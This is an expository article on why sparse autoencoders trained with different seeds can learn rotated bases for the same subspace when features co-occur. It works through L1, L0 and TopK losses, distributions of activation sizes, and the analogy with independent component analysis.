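# Rotational freedom among co-occurring features in sparse dictionary learning

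## What does it mean for two training runs to find different features in the same subspace?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that learn a set of directions from a data set and rewrite each vector in the data as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996 for patches of natural images. More recently, researchers have applied it to the activations of language models, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token of text, hoping that each direction corresponds to one thing the model represents. For this to work, the directions must be determined by the data and not by the particular training run. Rotational freedom is one way this condition can fail. Two runs can find the same subspace for a group of features, such as a plane inside a space of several thousand dimensions, but learn different directions within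 it.

### Dictionaries, codes and sparse autoencoders

The set of directions is the dictionary, and each direction, scaled to length one, is an atom. The code of an input lists how much of each atom goes into it. For example, with the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reproduce the input x = (3, 4) exactly, because five times d₃ is (3, 4). Reconstruction error is therefore the same for both codes, but the second is sparser. Its L0 count, the number of nonzero coefficients, is 1 rather than 2, and its L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, is 5 rather than 7.

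In practice the dictionary is unknown as well. Let the columns of X be the inputs, the columns of D the atoms and the columns of Z the codes. The standard objective, in the form it takes in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), is then to minimise over both D and Z

½‖X − DZ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢⱼ|, with no atom longer than 1.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets their relative weight. Without the limit on atom length, the penalty would have no effect, since one could keep doubling every atom and halving every coefficient, which halves the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction.

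A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that computes the code instead of searching for it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in two lines:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. The decoder sums the columns of W_dec, called atoms, weighted by the entries of the code z. A latent is one unit of the code together with its atom. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest entries, so the loss needs no separate sparsity penalty. With k = 1 and encoder weights equal to the three atoms above, the input x = (3, 4) produces the scores 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5d₃, which equals x.

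### What the objective leaves open

Suppose that the sparsity term is absent. Then for any invertible matrix R,

X ≈ DZ = (DR)(R⁻¹Z).

The dictionary DR with the codes R⁻¹Z gives the same product as D with Z, so the error is the same on every input. For example, suppose the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) have the code (3, 4). A shear turns the atoms into (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the code into (−1, 4). A rotation turns the atoms into (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and the code into (5, 0). Both still reconstruct the input (3, 4). *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) discusses this under its usual name, the rotation problem, although R can also stretch and shear. R can mix just three atoms out of a hundred thousand and leave the rest unchanged, and this local mixing is the kind that matters for features that occur together.

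The penalty determines how much of this freedom remains, and without one, all of it does. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) studies linear autoencoders, whose best solution with k units projects the data onto the k directions of greatest variance. Without a penalty, training finds the subspace these directions span but cannot find the directions themselves, because every invertible mixing of the k units has the same loss. The set of solutions is also unbounded, because one of the two matrix factors can grow without limit while the other shrinks, as *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) points out for the same problem.

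A squared penalty on both factors removes the stretching and shearing but keeps the rotations and reflections. The sum of squares is a squared length, which rotation preserves, as in the example, where 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². A stretch makes one factor larger as it makes the other smaller, and the total squared size of a matrix and its inverse is smallest when the matrix is a rotation or reflection. With a single unit and no penalty, the best encoder weight w₁ and decoder weight w₂ can lie anywhere on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. With a mild squared penalty, Kunin and colleagues find just two minima, which differ only in sign. With k units, a whole family of rotations remains. The singular value decomposition of the trained decoder recovers the principal directions, but the decoder's own columns, which researchers read as features, may sit at any angle to them.

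A sparsity penalty goes further, because it depends on the axes. The rotation that left the sum of squares at 25 changes the L1 penalty from 7 to 5. Two changes never affect it, reordering the atoms and flipping an atom's sign together with the sign of its coefficients. For p atoms that makes p! × 2ᵖ equivalent solutions, or 48 for a dictionary of three. Rescaling is no longer available once the atoms have a fixed length, a point already explicit in *Dictionary Identification* (2009). (Most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, which takes away the sign flip too.)

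*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* shows that no other matrix R turns *every* solution of the L1 problem into another solution. This rules out a symmetry that holds for all data, but on a particular data set, a second dictionary could still have the same loss as the first, or a loss so close that training could end at either. Such near-degenerate optima are the subject here. When the data and the objective do fix the atoms up to order and sign, the dictionary is identifiable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines identifiability as the requirement that independent training runs on unlimited data yield approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign.

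### The 30% result

The best-known test of this for SAEs on language models is *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026). Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations of the same language model, in the same order, varying only the seed, which sets the random initial weights. Their main test used SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on activations from a middle layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, over 8 billion tokens of text.

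Latents have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent of one SAE with exactly one latent of the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines reached 0.7. This threshold is demanding because two random directions in so many dimensions typically have a cosine of a few hundredths. EleutherAI, their research group, explained in an earlier report that it chose 0.7 because this threshold excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagree.

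By this rule, the two Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%, leaving about 92,000 latents in each without a counterpart. The cosines fell into two clusters, close matches and poor ones, so the result does not depend on many pairs just below the threshold. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, instead of one-to-one, barely changed the Pythia figure.

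The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. EleutherAI's earlier report gave 53%, not 42%, for the same layer and dictionary size. Agreement also depends heavily on settings, and SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritize consistency between runs, reports 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations with suitable design choices. However, that number is an average similarity between two dictionaries, while the percentages are shares of latents above a threshold, so they cannot be compared directly.

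Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which is not convex and so has many local optima where training can stop. This explains how two runs can reach different solutions. To interpret the 30%, we also need to know how those solutions are related.

### Noise, a different subspace, or a rotated basis

An unmatched atom may be noise, a direction that mostly reflects the initial weights. Both runs saw identical data in identical order, so the initial weights were the only source of randomness. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire most rarely tend to lack a counterpart. But many unmatched latents have clear explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell active from inactive examples with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run, at a cosine of 0.10,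 fired on short fragments inside longer words. Such explanations are weaker evidence against noise than they seem, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high scores of the same kind from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

The two runs may also have found real features in different subspaces. A dictionary has a limited number of atoms, and one run may use some of them for legal citations while the other uses them for chemical formulas. If so, training more seeds should gradually exhaust the pool of features, leaving fewer of each run's latents without a match in any other run. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training nine SAEs on Pythia. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell from 58% with two seeds to about 35% with nine, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. A modest pool of features would not produce this pattern, though a very large one might over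 only nine runs. Larger dictionaries, which can hold more of the pool, matched each other less. This also counts against the simplest version of the idea but doesn't rule it out, because a larger dictionary also learns rarer features.

The runs may instead have found the same subspace but learned different bases for it. The drawing shows a plane containing two features of the data. One run learned the atoms a₁ and a₂, and the other learned b₁ and b₂.

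```
  b2      a2      b1
    \     |     /
      \   |   /
        \ | /
          o ------- a1
```

Suppose that a₁ stands for legal text and a₂ for French, in a corpus where the two nearly always occur together. An input with equal amounts of both, (2, 2), has the code (2, 2) in the first run and (2.83, 0) in the second, where b₁ looks like a feature for French legal text. An input at (3, 1) has the codes (3, 1) and (2.83, −1.41). Both dictionaries span the same plane and reconstruct every point in it exactly, but someone who reads the atoms one by one will report two different sets of features.

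In this drawing, each b lies at 45° to its nearest a, a cosine of 0.707, so a nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold of 0.7 would barely count them as a match. In three dimensions, every match can fail. Suppose the first run has three perpendicular atoms of length one, and the second has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3, written in terms of those three. The second set is also perpendicular and of length one, and it spans exactly the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67. The rule would therefore match no latents, even though the subspaces are identical. Since the possible bases form a continuous range, new seeds could keep producing unmatched atoms indefinitely. The levelling-off across nine seeds is consistent with this, but equally consistent with noise.

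How a researcher should treat an unmatched latent depends on why it is unmatched. If it is noise, it is best discarded. If the runs found features in different subspaces, those features are worth pooling. If the runs found rotated bases of the same subspace, pooling only adds redundant descriptions, and it is better to study the subspace as a whole. All three cases involve retraining the dictionary on a fixed model. *Features of SAEs are universal* addresses a different problem, the rotations between independently trained language models, whose activations themselves differ.

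Gerasimov and colleagues ask whether a missing direction is absent from the new dictionary or whether the SAE has learned another basis for the same region. They favour the second answer for many unstable features but concede that their evidence does not prove it for all of them. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a result that seems to count against the second answer. They expected atoms in crowded parts of a dictionary to have room to rotate and therefore to recur less often from seed to seed, but in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m the crowded atoms recurred more often than the isolated ones. However, they measure crowding as the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours, which does not capture how often the latents fire together. In the plane above, a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, so neither adds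 to the other's crowding, but they can still rotate if the features they represent almost never occur apart.

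## How does a sparsity penalty fix the axes, and how does co-occurrence weaken it?

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a sparsity penalty depends on the axes because rotating the atoms and codes together generally destroys zeros in the codes. An input that activates every feature in the rotated subspace is an exception, because its code has no zeros there to lose. If two features nearly always fire together, nearly all the inputs that activate either one are exceptions, so rotation destroys few zeros and the penalty only weakly fixes the axes. The size of this effect can be computed exactly with just two features.

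### Two features and one angle

The calculation below does not come from a paper, though published formulas contain special cases of it. Let e₁ and e₂ be the perpendicular, unit-length directions of two features. On each input, a feature is either off or active. An active feature's size is drawn from a standard Gaussian, so it can be negative. These draws are independent of each other and of which features are active. An input is x = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂, where aᵢ is the size of feature i and is zero when that feature is off. Write P(both) for the probability that both features are active, and q for the probability of a solo activation, meaning that exactly one is active.

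Now take a dictionary that is rotated by an angle θ from the true directions:

d₁ = cos θ e₁ + sin θ e₂, d₂ = −sin θ e₁ + cos θ e₂.

The codes that reproduce x exactly are

z₁ = a₁ cos θ + a₂ sin θ, z₂ = −a₁ sin θ + a₂ cos θ.

The L1 cost of an input is |z₁| + |z₂|. When both features are active, z₁ is a sum of two independent Gaussians with variances cos²θ and sin²θ. These add up to 1, so z₁ is a standard Gaussian at every angle, and so is z₂. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), about 0.80, so a joint input costs 2√(2/π) on average whatever θ is. When only the first feature is active, the codes are a₁ cos θ and −a₁ sin θ, and the average cost is √(2/π)(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). The same holds when only the second is active, and an input with neither feature costs nothing. Weighting each case by its probability gives

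E[L1] = √(2/π) · [2·P(both) + q(|cos θ| + |sin θ|)].

Only the solo activations depend on θ. A single joint input can become cheaper or dearer under rotation, as when the code (3, 4) became (5, 0) in the earlier example, but with Gaussian sizes these changes cancel on average. (Other size distributions break this balance and can favour particular axes, right or wrong.)

The sum |cos θ| + |sin θ| equals 1 when the atoms lie along the true directions, up to order and sign, and rises to √2 at 45°. The penalty at 45° therefore exceeds its minimum by √(2/π)(√2 − 1)q, or about 0.33q. Near θ = 0 the sum is approximately 1 + |θ|, so the penalty rises linearly on both sides, by about 0.80q per radian. The minimum is a kink, like that of |θ|, rather than smooth, like that of θ².

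Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, call a minimum of this kind sharp and note that it should withstand small perturbations. Suppose that something in the example, such as a third feature correlated with the first two, pushes the basis to one side. A smooth minimum would shift under any push, but this one stays exactly at the true axes if the slope of the push is below 0.80q and moves if the slope is larger. The true basis can therefore withstand more interference when q is larger.

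The kink also depends on exact reconstruction. When the objective trades error against a penalty of weight λ, the best code sets any coefficient smaller than λ to zero. On a solo input of size a, a tilt of less than about λ/|a| then produces a small reconstruction error instead of a second active latent. The excess loss therefore grows as θ² at first, which rounds off the bottom of the kink. This excess still comes only from solo activations, so it remains proportional to q.

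### The cost of a wrong basis in numbers

Suppose two features are each active on 5% of inputs. With the true axes, the expected L1 penalty is √(2/π) × 0.1, or about 0.080, regardless of how often the features occur together. This is because 2·P(both) + q, where q is the probability that exactly one is active, always equals the sum of their activation probabilities.

If the features fire independently, P(both) is 0.0025 and q is 0.095, and the sparsity penalty is 39% higher for the dictionary at 45° than for the true one. If each feature accompanies the other on 98% of its activations, q falls to 0.002 and the excess to about 0.8%. With perfect co-occurrence, the excess is exactly zero at every angle. The relative excess at 45° is always 41% of the share of activations that are solo, so it depends on how often the features fire separately when they do occur, not on how rare they are.

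Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, derive the expected L1 penalty for any number of features, each active independently with probability p. For two perpendicular features and a rotated dictionary, their expression reduces to the formula above with P(both) = p² and q = 2p(1 − p). Their other model draws a fixed number of active features at random. Neither model allows co-occurrence to vary while each feature's own frequency stays fixed, as the 98% case requires.

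Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the sharpness of the minimum. Their bound uses a constant that, for independent firing, is at least p(1 − p)√(2/π), where p(1 − p) = q/2. Their definition of the constant also covers dependent firing, and for a pair in which each feature fires alone equally often, the constant is again (q/2)√(2/π). The slope their theorem guarantees is then half the slope computed here, as expected of a general lower bound.

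A simulation in *Dictionary Identification* suggests that the penalty can fix the axes even with few zeros. It uses 1,000 points made from two nearly perpendicular atoms. Each atom is active with probability 0.7, so 49% of the points contain both atoms and only 42% contain exactly one. The L1 cost, plotted against the angles of both atoms, has minima only at the true pair and the same pair in swapped order.

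### Perfect co-occurrence frees only rotations

At q = 0 the penalty has no preferred angle θ, but it still constrains the dictionary. Let the two atoms stand at any angle φ to each other. As they come closer to parallel, reproducing an input takes larger and larger coefficients that partly cancel. Each coefficient is now a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/sin φ, and the expected cost is

2·P(both)·√(2/π) / |sin φ|.

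The average L1 penalty is smallest when the two atoms are perpendicular. It is 15% higher at 60° and twice as high at 30°. It is the same for every perpendicular pair, so minimizing it rules out shears but still allows rotations and reflections. A squared penalty leaves the same freedom in a linear autoencoder for any data, while the L1 penalty leaves it here because the two features always occur together.

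The formula with q adds the solo activations of both features, so it does not distinguish the case where only one of them ever appears alone. Suppose that legal text sometimes appears without French, but French never appears without legal text. Tilting the legal atom raises the penalty in proportion to the angle, because every solo input then needs the French atom as well. Tilting only the French atom leaves the penalty on solo inputs unchanged and raises it on joint inputs by an amount that grows with the square of the angle. The true pair is still a local minimum, but the penalty has a kink there when the legal atom tilts and is smooth when only the French atom tilts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with non-negative codes, such a nested pair cannot be an optimum.

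### Counting active latents

With the true axes, the L0 count is one for a solo input and two for a joint input. Rotating the axes by any angle that is not a multiple of 90° raises the count for a solo input to two. The count for a joint input stays at two, because with continuous sizes a coefficient has zero probability of cancelling to exactly zero. The expected count therefore rises from 2·P(both) + q to 2·P(both) + 2q.

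In the numerical example, this excess is 95% for independent firing, 2% for 98% co-occurrence and zero for perfect co-occurrence. These figures are larger than for L1, but the excess is the same at 1° as at 45°, so it has no slope to guide training back to the true axes. With perfect co-occurrence, shears also leave the L0 count unchanged, since each input needs two latents whichever two distinct atoms in the plane are used. *Dictionary Identification* gives two further reasons for preferring L1: finding the code with the most zeros is computationally intractable in general, even for one signal and a known dictionary, and the exact count is unstable under noise.

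The extra latent does not mean that information is lost. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the latents, can give identical outputs before and after a rotation. A probe restricted to a few latents may give different outputs, because the rotation spreads one signal over both coordinates.

A TopK SAE limits each input to k active latents instead of penalizing their activations, so rotating the basis increases the loss only when too few of the k places are available to the pair. If only one place is available on a solo input, the SAE keeps the larger coefficient, and for θ up to 45° the squared error is a² sin²θ. Averaged over inputs, this adds q sin²θ to the loss, a term that is smooth at its minimum and reaches q/2 at 45°. If two places are available, reconstruction is exact at every angle, so rotation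 adds nothing to the loss, however large q is. Because k stays the same on inputs with fewer active features, a solo input is, other things equal, more likely than a joint one to have a spare place. An L1 penalty, by contrast, applies to the second latent on every solo input.

Experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) fit this account. They used data generated from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlated firing and an average of 11 features active at once. The SAEs were trained with the BatchTopK rule, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch. The SAE recovered the true features when this average was set to 11. At 18, some latents mixed several features, though many stayed correct.

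With a budget of 5, every latent was a mixture, this time because the loss favoured the wrong basis. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same budget. Mixtures from too small a budget were also harder to undo with further training. Lowering the budget from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that mixtures from a tight budget are local minima, while the loss does not favour those from a generous budget. Their active features have positive sizes and often occur separately, so the experiment tests the role of the budget but provides little evidence about small q.

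Language-model SAEs show the same pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and classed a feature as unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of other runs. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 11.8%. In an L1-penalised SAE with about 62 active latents, 0.3% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with 64. Spare places would produce both differences. But the L1 SAE also explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89%), so it may be more stable partly because it leaves out the directions that are hardest to identify.

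### Larger groups

Now let a group have g features, of which s, chosen at random, are active whenever the group is. A rotation that mixes only two of them, i and j, changes the expected L1 cost only through inputs on which one of the two is active and the other is not. Given that the group is active, this has probability

qᵢⱼ = 2s(g − s) / (g(g − 1)),

and the slope of the kink is again √(2/π) times this number. The constant that Wang and colleagues give for this model is exactly half as large, as in the case of the pair. When s is 2 or more, the group never has a solo activation in the strict sense, yet its axes are fixed as long as s is smaller than g. What matters is that any two of the features sometimes separate.

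Rotations can also mix the whole group at once. Each rotated atom has g components along the true directions, and on a given input its coefficient is a Gaussian whose standard deviation is the length ℓ of its components along the active features. With the true axes, the expected L1 penalty is s√(2/π). The worst rotation spreads every atom evenly over all g features, so each ℓ is √(s/g) and the total expected penalty is √(sg)·√(2/π). The largest possible excess, relative to the penalty with the true axes, is therefore √(g/s) − 1. The figures for a group of eight are below.

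| Active at a time | Chance that a given pair separates | Largest L1 excess | L0 excess when every atom mixes all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 25% | 183% | 700% |
| 4 of 8 | 57% | 41% | 100% |
| 7 of 8 | 25% | 7% | 14% |
| 8 of 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether one or seven features are active, one feature of a given pair is active without the other equally often, so a small rotation of two atoms raises the sparsity penalty by the same amount in both rows. But the largest possible increase is far smaller in relative terms when seven are active.

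The same reasoning covers any pattern of co-occurrence. Since the length ℓ is never more than 1, ℓ ≥ ℓ². The sum of ℓ² over all the rotated atoms equals the number of active features, which is also the expected L1 penalty of the true axes in units of √(2/π). No rotation can therefore have a lower expected penalty than the true axes. A rotation ties with them only if every ℓ is 0 or 1 on every input, which requires each atom to mix only features that are always active together. For perpendicular features with independent Gaussian sizes, the rotations that L1 leaves free are exactly those within groups that co-occur perfectly. Overlapping directions can change this result, and the general theorems cover them.

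### A flat loss and a slow one

Two runs may end at different angles because the loss is flat under rotation or because training stopped before the rotation was complete. With perfect co-occurrence the loss is flat, so more data cannot fix the axes. At q = 0.002 the loss is not flat, and a billion inputs contain about two million solo activations, which is ample to fix them.

The slopes from joint inputs cancel exactly only on average, so a finite sample leaves a random tilt. Each joint input contributes a slope at θ = 0 with mean zero and standard deviation 0.85. A billion inputs include 49 million joint ones, whose slopes sum to roughly 6,000 in one direction or the other. Each solo activation contributes a slope of 0.80, for a total of 1.6 million. The resulting kink is about 270 times as strong as the random tilt, so the minimum stays exactly at the true axes. The two would be equally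 strong at about 14,000 inputs, of which only 28 would be solo.

The number of inputs at which the two balance is proportional to P(both)/q², so halving a small q roughly quadruples it. The theorem in *Dictionary Identification* similarly requires more than πK/(2(1 − p)²) samples for K features that fire independently with probability p. When p is close to 1, q is about 2(1 − p), so this requirement also grows as 1/q². For three features, it is about 19 samples at p = 0.5 and 471 at p = 0.9. In the paper's two illustrations, a set of 20 samples at p = 0.5 met the condition for a local minimum, but a set of 100 at p = 0.9 did not.

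Co-occurrence should also make the minimum slower to reach. Between 0° and 45°, the gradient that rotates the basis towards the true axes is about 0.80q(cos θ − sin θ). Going from independent firing to 98% co-occurrence divides this gradient by 47.5, so plain gradient descent with the same learning rate needs about 48 times as many steps for the same rotation. The gradient also vanishes at 45°, so a run that starts close to that angle takes longer still. The theorems of Wu and Yu and of Wang and colleagues describe only where the minima lie, so this slowdown is a prediction from the calculation, not an observed result.

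Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps by the size of recent gradients, which could offset part of the factor of 48, but they cannot remove the noise. Gerasimov and colleagues train on batches of 8,192 inputs. Near θ = 0, the average pull towards the true axes in a batch of that size is about 23 times its random fluctuation when the features fire independently. At q = 0.002 it is only about three quarters of the fluctuation, so a single step is often in the wrong direction. Over the roughly 122,000 batches in a billion inputs, the pull still adds up and the noise largely averages out, provided that the learning rate does not become too small before the rotation is complete.

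The most relevant evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off, dropping only from 9.8% at one billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. If slow rotation at a moderately small q were the whole explanation, the share should have kept falling towards zero. The plateau suggests that the loss is flat for many of the remaining unstable features, or that their instability has another cause.

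But a wide spread of q values could look much the same. The time needed to rotate a pair grows as 1/q, so if q ranges over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in training would settle only the pairs in the next tenfold range of q. The stable share was still rising at the end, though ever more slowly, as one would expect if some pairs were still rotating.

An intervention could separate the two explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used one in a smaller experiment with five features, an average of two of them active. They started an SAE at the true dictionary with its budget set slightly too low, at 1.8, and it moved away, which showed that the loss itself drives the mixing. For co-occurrence, one could take a trained dictionary, rotate a pair of atoms that nearly always fire together by 30°, and resume training. The pair would not tend to return if the loss is flat, but would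 drift back at a rate proportional to q if convergence is only slow.

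## How does the distribution of activation sizes affect the choice of axes?

In the two-feature calculation, joint inputs had no influence on the axes because the sizes were independent Gaussians of equal variance, for which the gains and losses from rotation cancel. They may not cancel for other distributions. To isolate this effect, the cases below assume that the two features are always active together, so no solo activations fix the axes. The codes are still signed and the directions e₁ and e₂ are still perpendicular. Only the distribution of the sizes a₁ and a₂ changes from case to case. Numbers without a named source come from direct calculation, not from published results.

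### Heavy and light tails

At 45° the codes of an input are (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2. For any two numbers, |a₁ + a₂| + |a₂ − a₁| is twice the larger of |a₁| and |a₂|. The L1 cost at 45° is therefore

√2 · max(|a₁|, |a₂|),

while the cost on the true axes is |a₁| + |a₂|. An input with sizes 10 and 1 costs 11 on the true axes and 14.1 at 45°. An input with sizes 10 and 8 costs 18 on the true axes and still only 14.1 at 45°. The two costs are equal when the smaller size is √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the larger. The true axes therefore win on average if one feature usually dominates the other, and the 45° basis wins if the two sizes are usually similar.

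Independent Laplace sizes are of the first kind. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so very small and very large values are more common than under a Gaussian of the same variance. If the average absolute size is 1, the average L1 penalty is 2 on the true axes. The larger of the two absolute sizes averages 1.5, so the penalty in the 45° basis averages √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.12, which is 6.1% more. Sizes spread uniformly between −1 and 1 have no tails. The average penalty is then 1 on the true axes, and the larger absolute size averages 2/3, so the penalty in the 45° basis averages √2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.943, which is 5.7% less.

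In a TopK SAE, activation sizes affect the choice of axes only if the SAE can keep just one of the pair's two codes. It then drops the smaller code, which gives a squared error of min(a₁², a₂²) on the true axes and (|a₁| − |a₂|)²/2 on axes rotated by 45°. The two bases rank in the same order as under L1, but the differences between them are much larger.

| Independent sizes | L1 cost at 45°, relative to the true axes | Squared error at 45° with one place, relative to the true axes |
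|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 6.1% more | 100% more |
| Gaussian, equal variances | equal | equal |
| Uniform | 5.7% less | 50% less |
| +1 or −1 | 29% less | no error at all |

In the last row, the inputs are the four corners of a square and the atoms at 45° point at those corners, so each input needs one latent instead of two. The true axes have the highest loss of any rotation, and the loss has a sharp minimum at 45°. Every seed therefore leads to the same wrong basis, and a comparison across seeds would show perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues prove that only the true dictionary can be a sharp minimum, but their theorem assumes that active coefficients almost never cancel exactly. They note that coefficients of ±1 violate this assumption.

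Solo inputs, which activate only one feature, favor the correct axes. With uniform sizes, the 45° basis still has the lower L1 penalty as long as there are fewer than about 28 solo inputs for every 100 joint ones. For sizes of ±1, the limit is about 141. The earlier example with 98% co-occurrence had only about four, so the 45° basis would have had the lower penalty under either distribution.

### Unequal variances

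If the sizes are again independent Gaussians, but with standard deviations of 2 and 1, both codes have a standard deviation of √2.5, or 1.58, at 45°. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the standard deviations, which is 3 on the true axes and 3.16 at 45°, or 5.4% higher. The difference shrinks quickly as the variances approach each other. With standard deviations of 1.1 and 1, it is only 0.1%.

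This comparison covers only perpendicular atoms, and neither the L1 objective nor an SAE requires atoms to be perpendicular. Take the atoms (√2, 1)/√3 and (√2, −1)/√3, which are about 71° apart. Each code has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the cost is again proportional to 3, exactly as on the true axes. For standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the same holds for every pair of the form

(√σ₁ cos ψ, √σ₂ sin ψ) and (−√σ₁ sin ψ, √σ₂ cos ψ),

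with each atom scaled to length one. The cost is proportional to σ₁ + σ₂ whatever the angle ψ, and no other pair costs less. If the variances are equal, these pairs are the ordinary rotations. If they are unequal, the same freedom remains in a skewed form, in which the atom of the weaker feature turns further than that of the stronger one. A difference in variance therefore fixes the axes only when something else keeps the atoms perpendicular, as in principal component analysis.

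### Correlated sizes

The sizes of two features may also be correlated. For example, passages with a strong legal signal may tend to have a strong French signal too. For Gaussian sizes with equal variances and correlation ρ, the direction of greatest variance lies at 45° to both features, however weak the correlation. Among perpendicular pairs, the L1 penalty is lowest on these principal axes, where it is proportional to √(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ), and highest on the true axes, where it is proportional to 2. The penalty is 3.4% lower on the principal axes at ρ = 0.5 and 15% lower at ρ = 0.9. One atom would then represent French legal text, and the other would represent the difference between the French and legal signals. If the atoms don't have to be perpendicular, other pairs have the same penalty as the principal axes, but none of them contains both true directions.

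Two features' sizes can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in a way that favours a wrong basis. Wang and colleagues construct a case with two perpendicular features, each active with probability 0.67, whose sizes have a correlation of +0.98 in half of the draws and −0.98 in the other half. The overall correlation is zero, but the two sizes nearly always have similar magnitudes. With 2,000 samples, the true dictionary was a sharp local minimum of the L1 objective but not the global minimum. The formulas above give the 45° basis an L1 objective about 1.5% lower, because that basis reduces the total for inputs with both features active by more than it increases the total for the many inputs with only one. Both bases are local minima, so which one a run reaches could depend on its starting point.

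### Why a round distribution leaves every rotation tied

These results depend on the shape of the cloud that the joint inputs form in the plane. Independent Laplace sizes produce streaks along the true axes, independent uniform sizes fill a square, and independent Gaussians of equal variance produce a round cloud. If the cloud looks the same in every direction, rotating the dictionary leaves the distribution of the codes unchanged. Any loss that depends only on the codes and the reconstruction error, such as the L1 penalty, the L0 count or the TopK error at any budget, then has the same average at every angle. The argument applies to groups of any size, provided the rest of the input contains no information about the direction within the group's subspace.

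Gaussian sizes are sufficient for all rotations to tie, but not necessary. Suppose we take two independent Gaussian sizes and multiply both by 3 on half of the inputs. Each size now has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the two are no longer independent, because a large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely. The cloud is still round, so all rotations still tie. In the Laplace case, heavy tails fixed the axes only because the sizes were also independent.

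Stretching a round cloud produces an elliptical one. In any elliptical distribution, a code's average absolute value is proportional to its standard deviation, so the skewed ties found for unequal Gaussians occur there too.

A finite sample is never perfectly rotationally symmetric, so the L1 penalty varies slightly with the choice of axes by chance. With a million joint inputs and Gaussian sizes, the penalties at 0° and 45° typically differ by about 0.02%. Two runs on the same data share this difference, but it may be too small to affect which axes they learn.

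### Independent component analysis

Statisticians met the same limit when they tried to separate mixed signals. In independent component analysis (ICA), the observed vector is x = As, where the entries of s are unknown sources, such as the voices of several people speaking at once, and A is an unknown mixing matrix. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as statistically independent as possible. Principal component analysis only makes them uncorrelated, which leaves a rotation undetermined.

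Comon's identifiability theorem assumes that A is square and invertible, that the sources are mutually independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. The data then determine A up to the order and scale of its columns. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that the condition on Gaussian sources is both necessary and sufficient when there are no more sources than observed dimensions. If several sources are Gaussian, the others can still be separated, and the rotational freedom is confined to the Gaussian ones.

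According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon's proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem. For this pair, the theorem implies that a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ can be independent only if both sizes are Gaussian. For Laplace or uniform sizes, the codes at 45° are uncorrelated but dependent, and this dependence shows that the basis is wrong.

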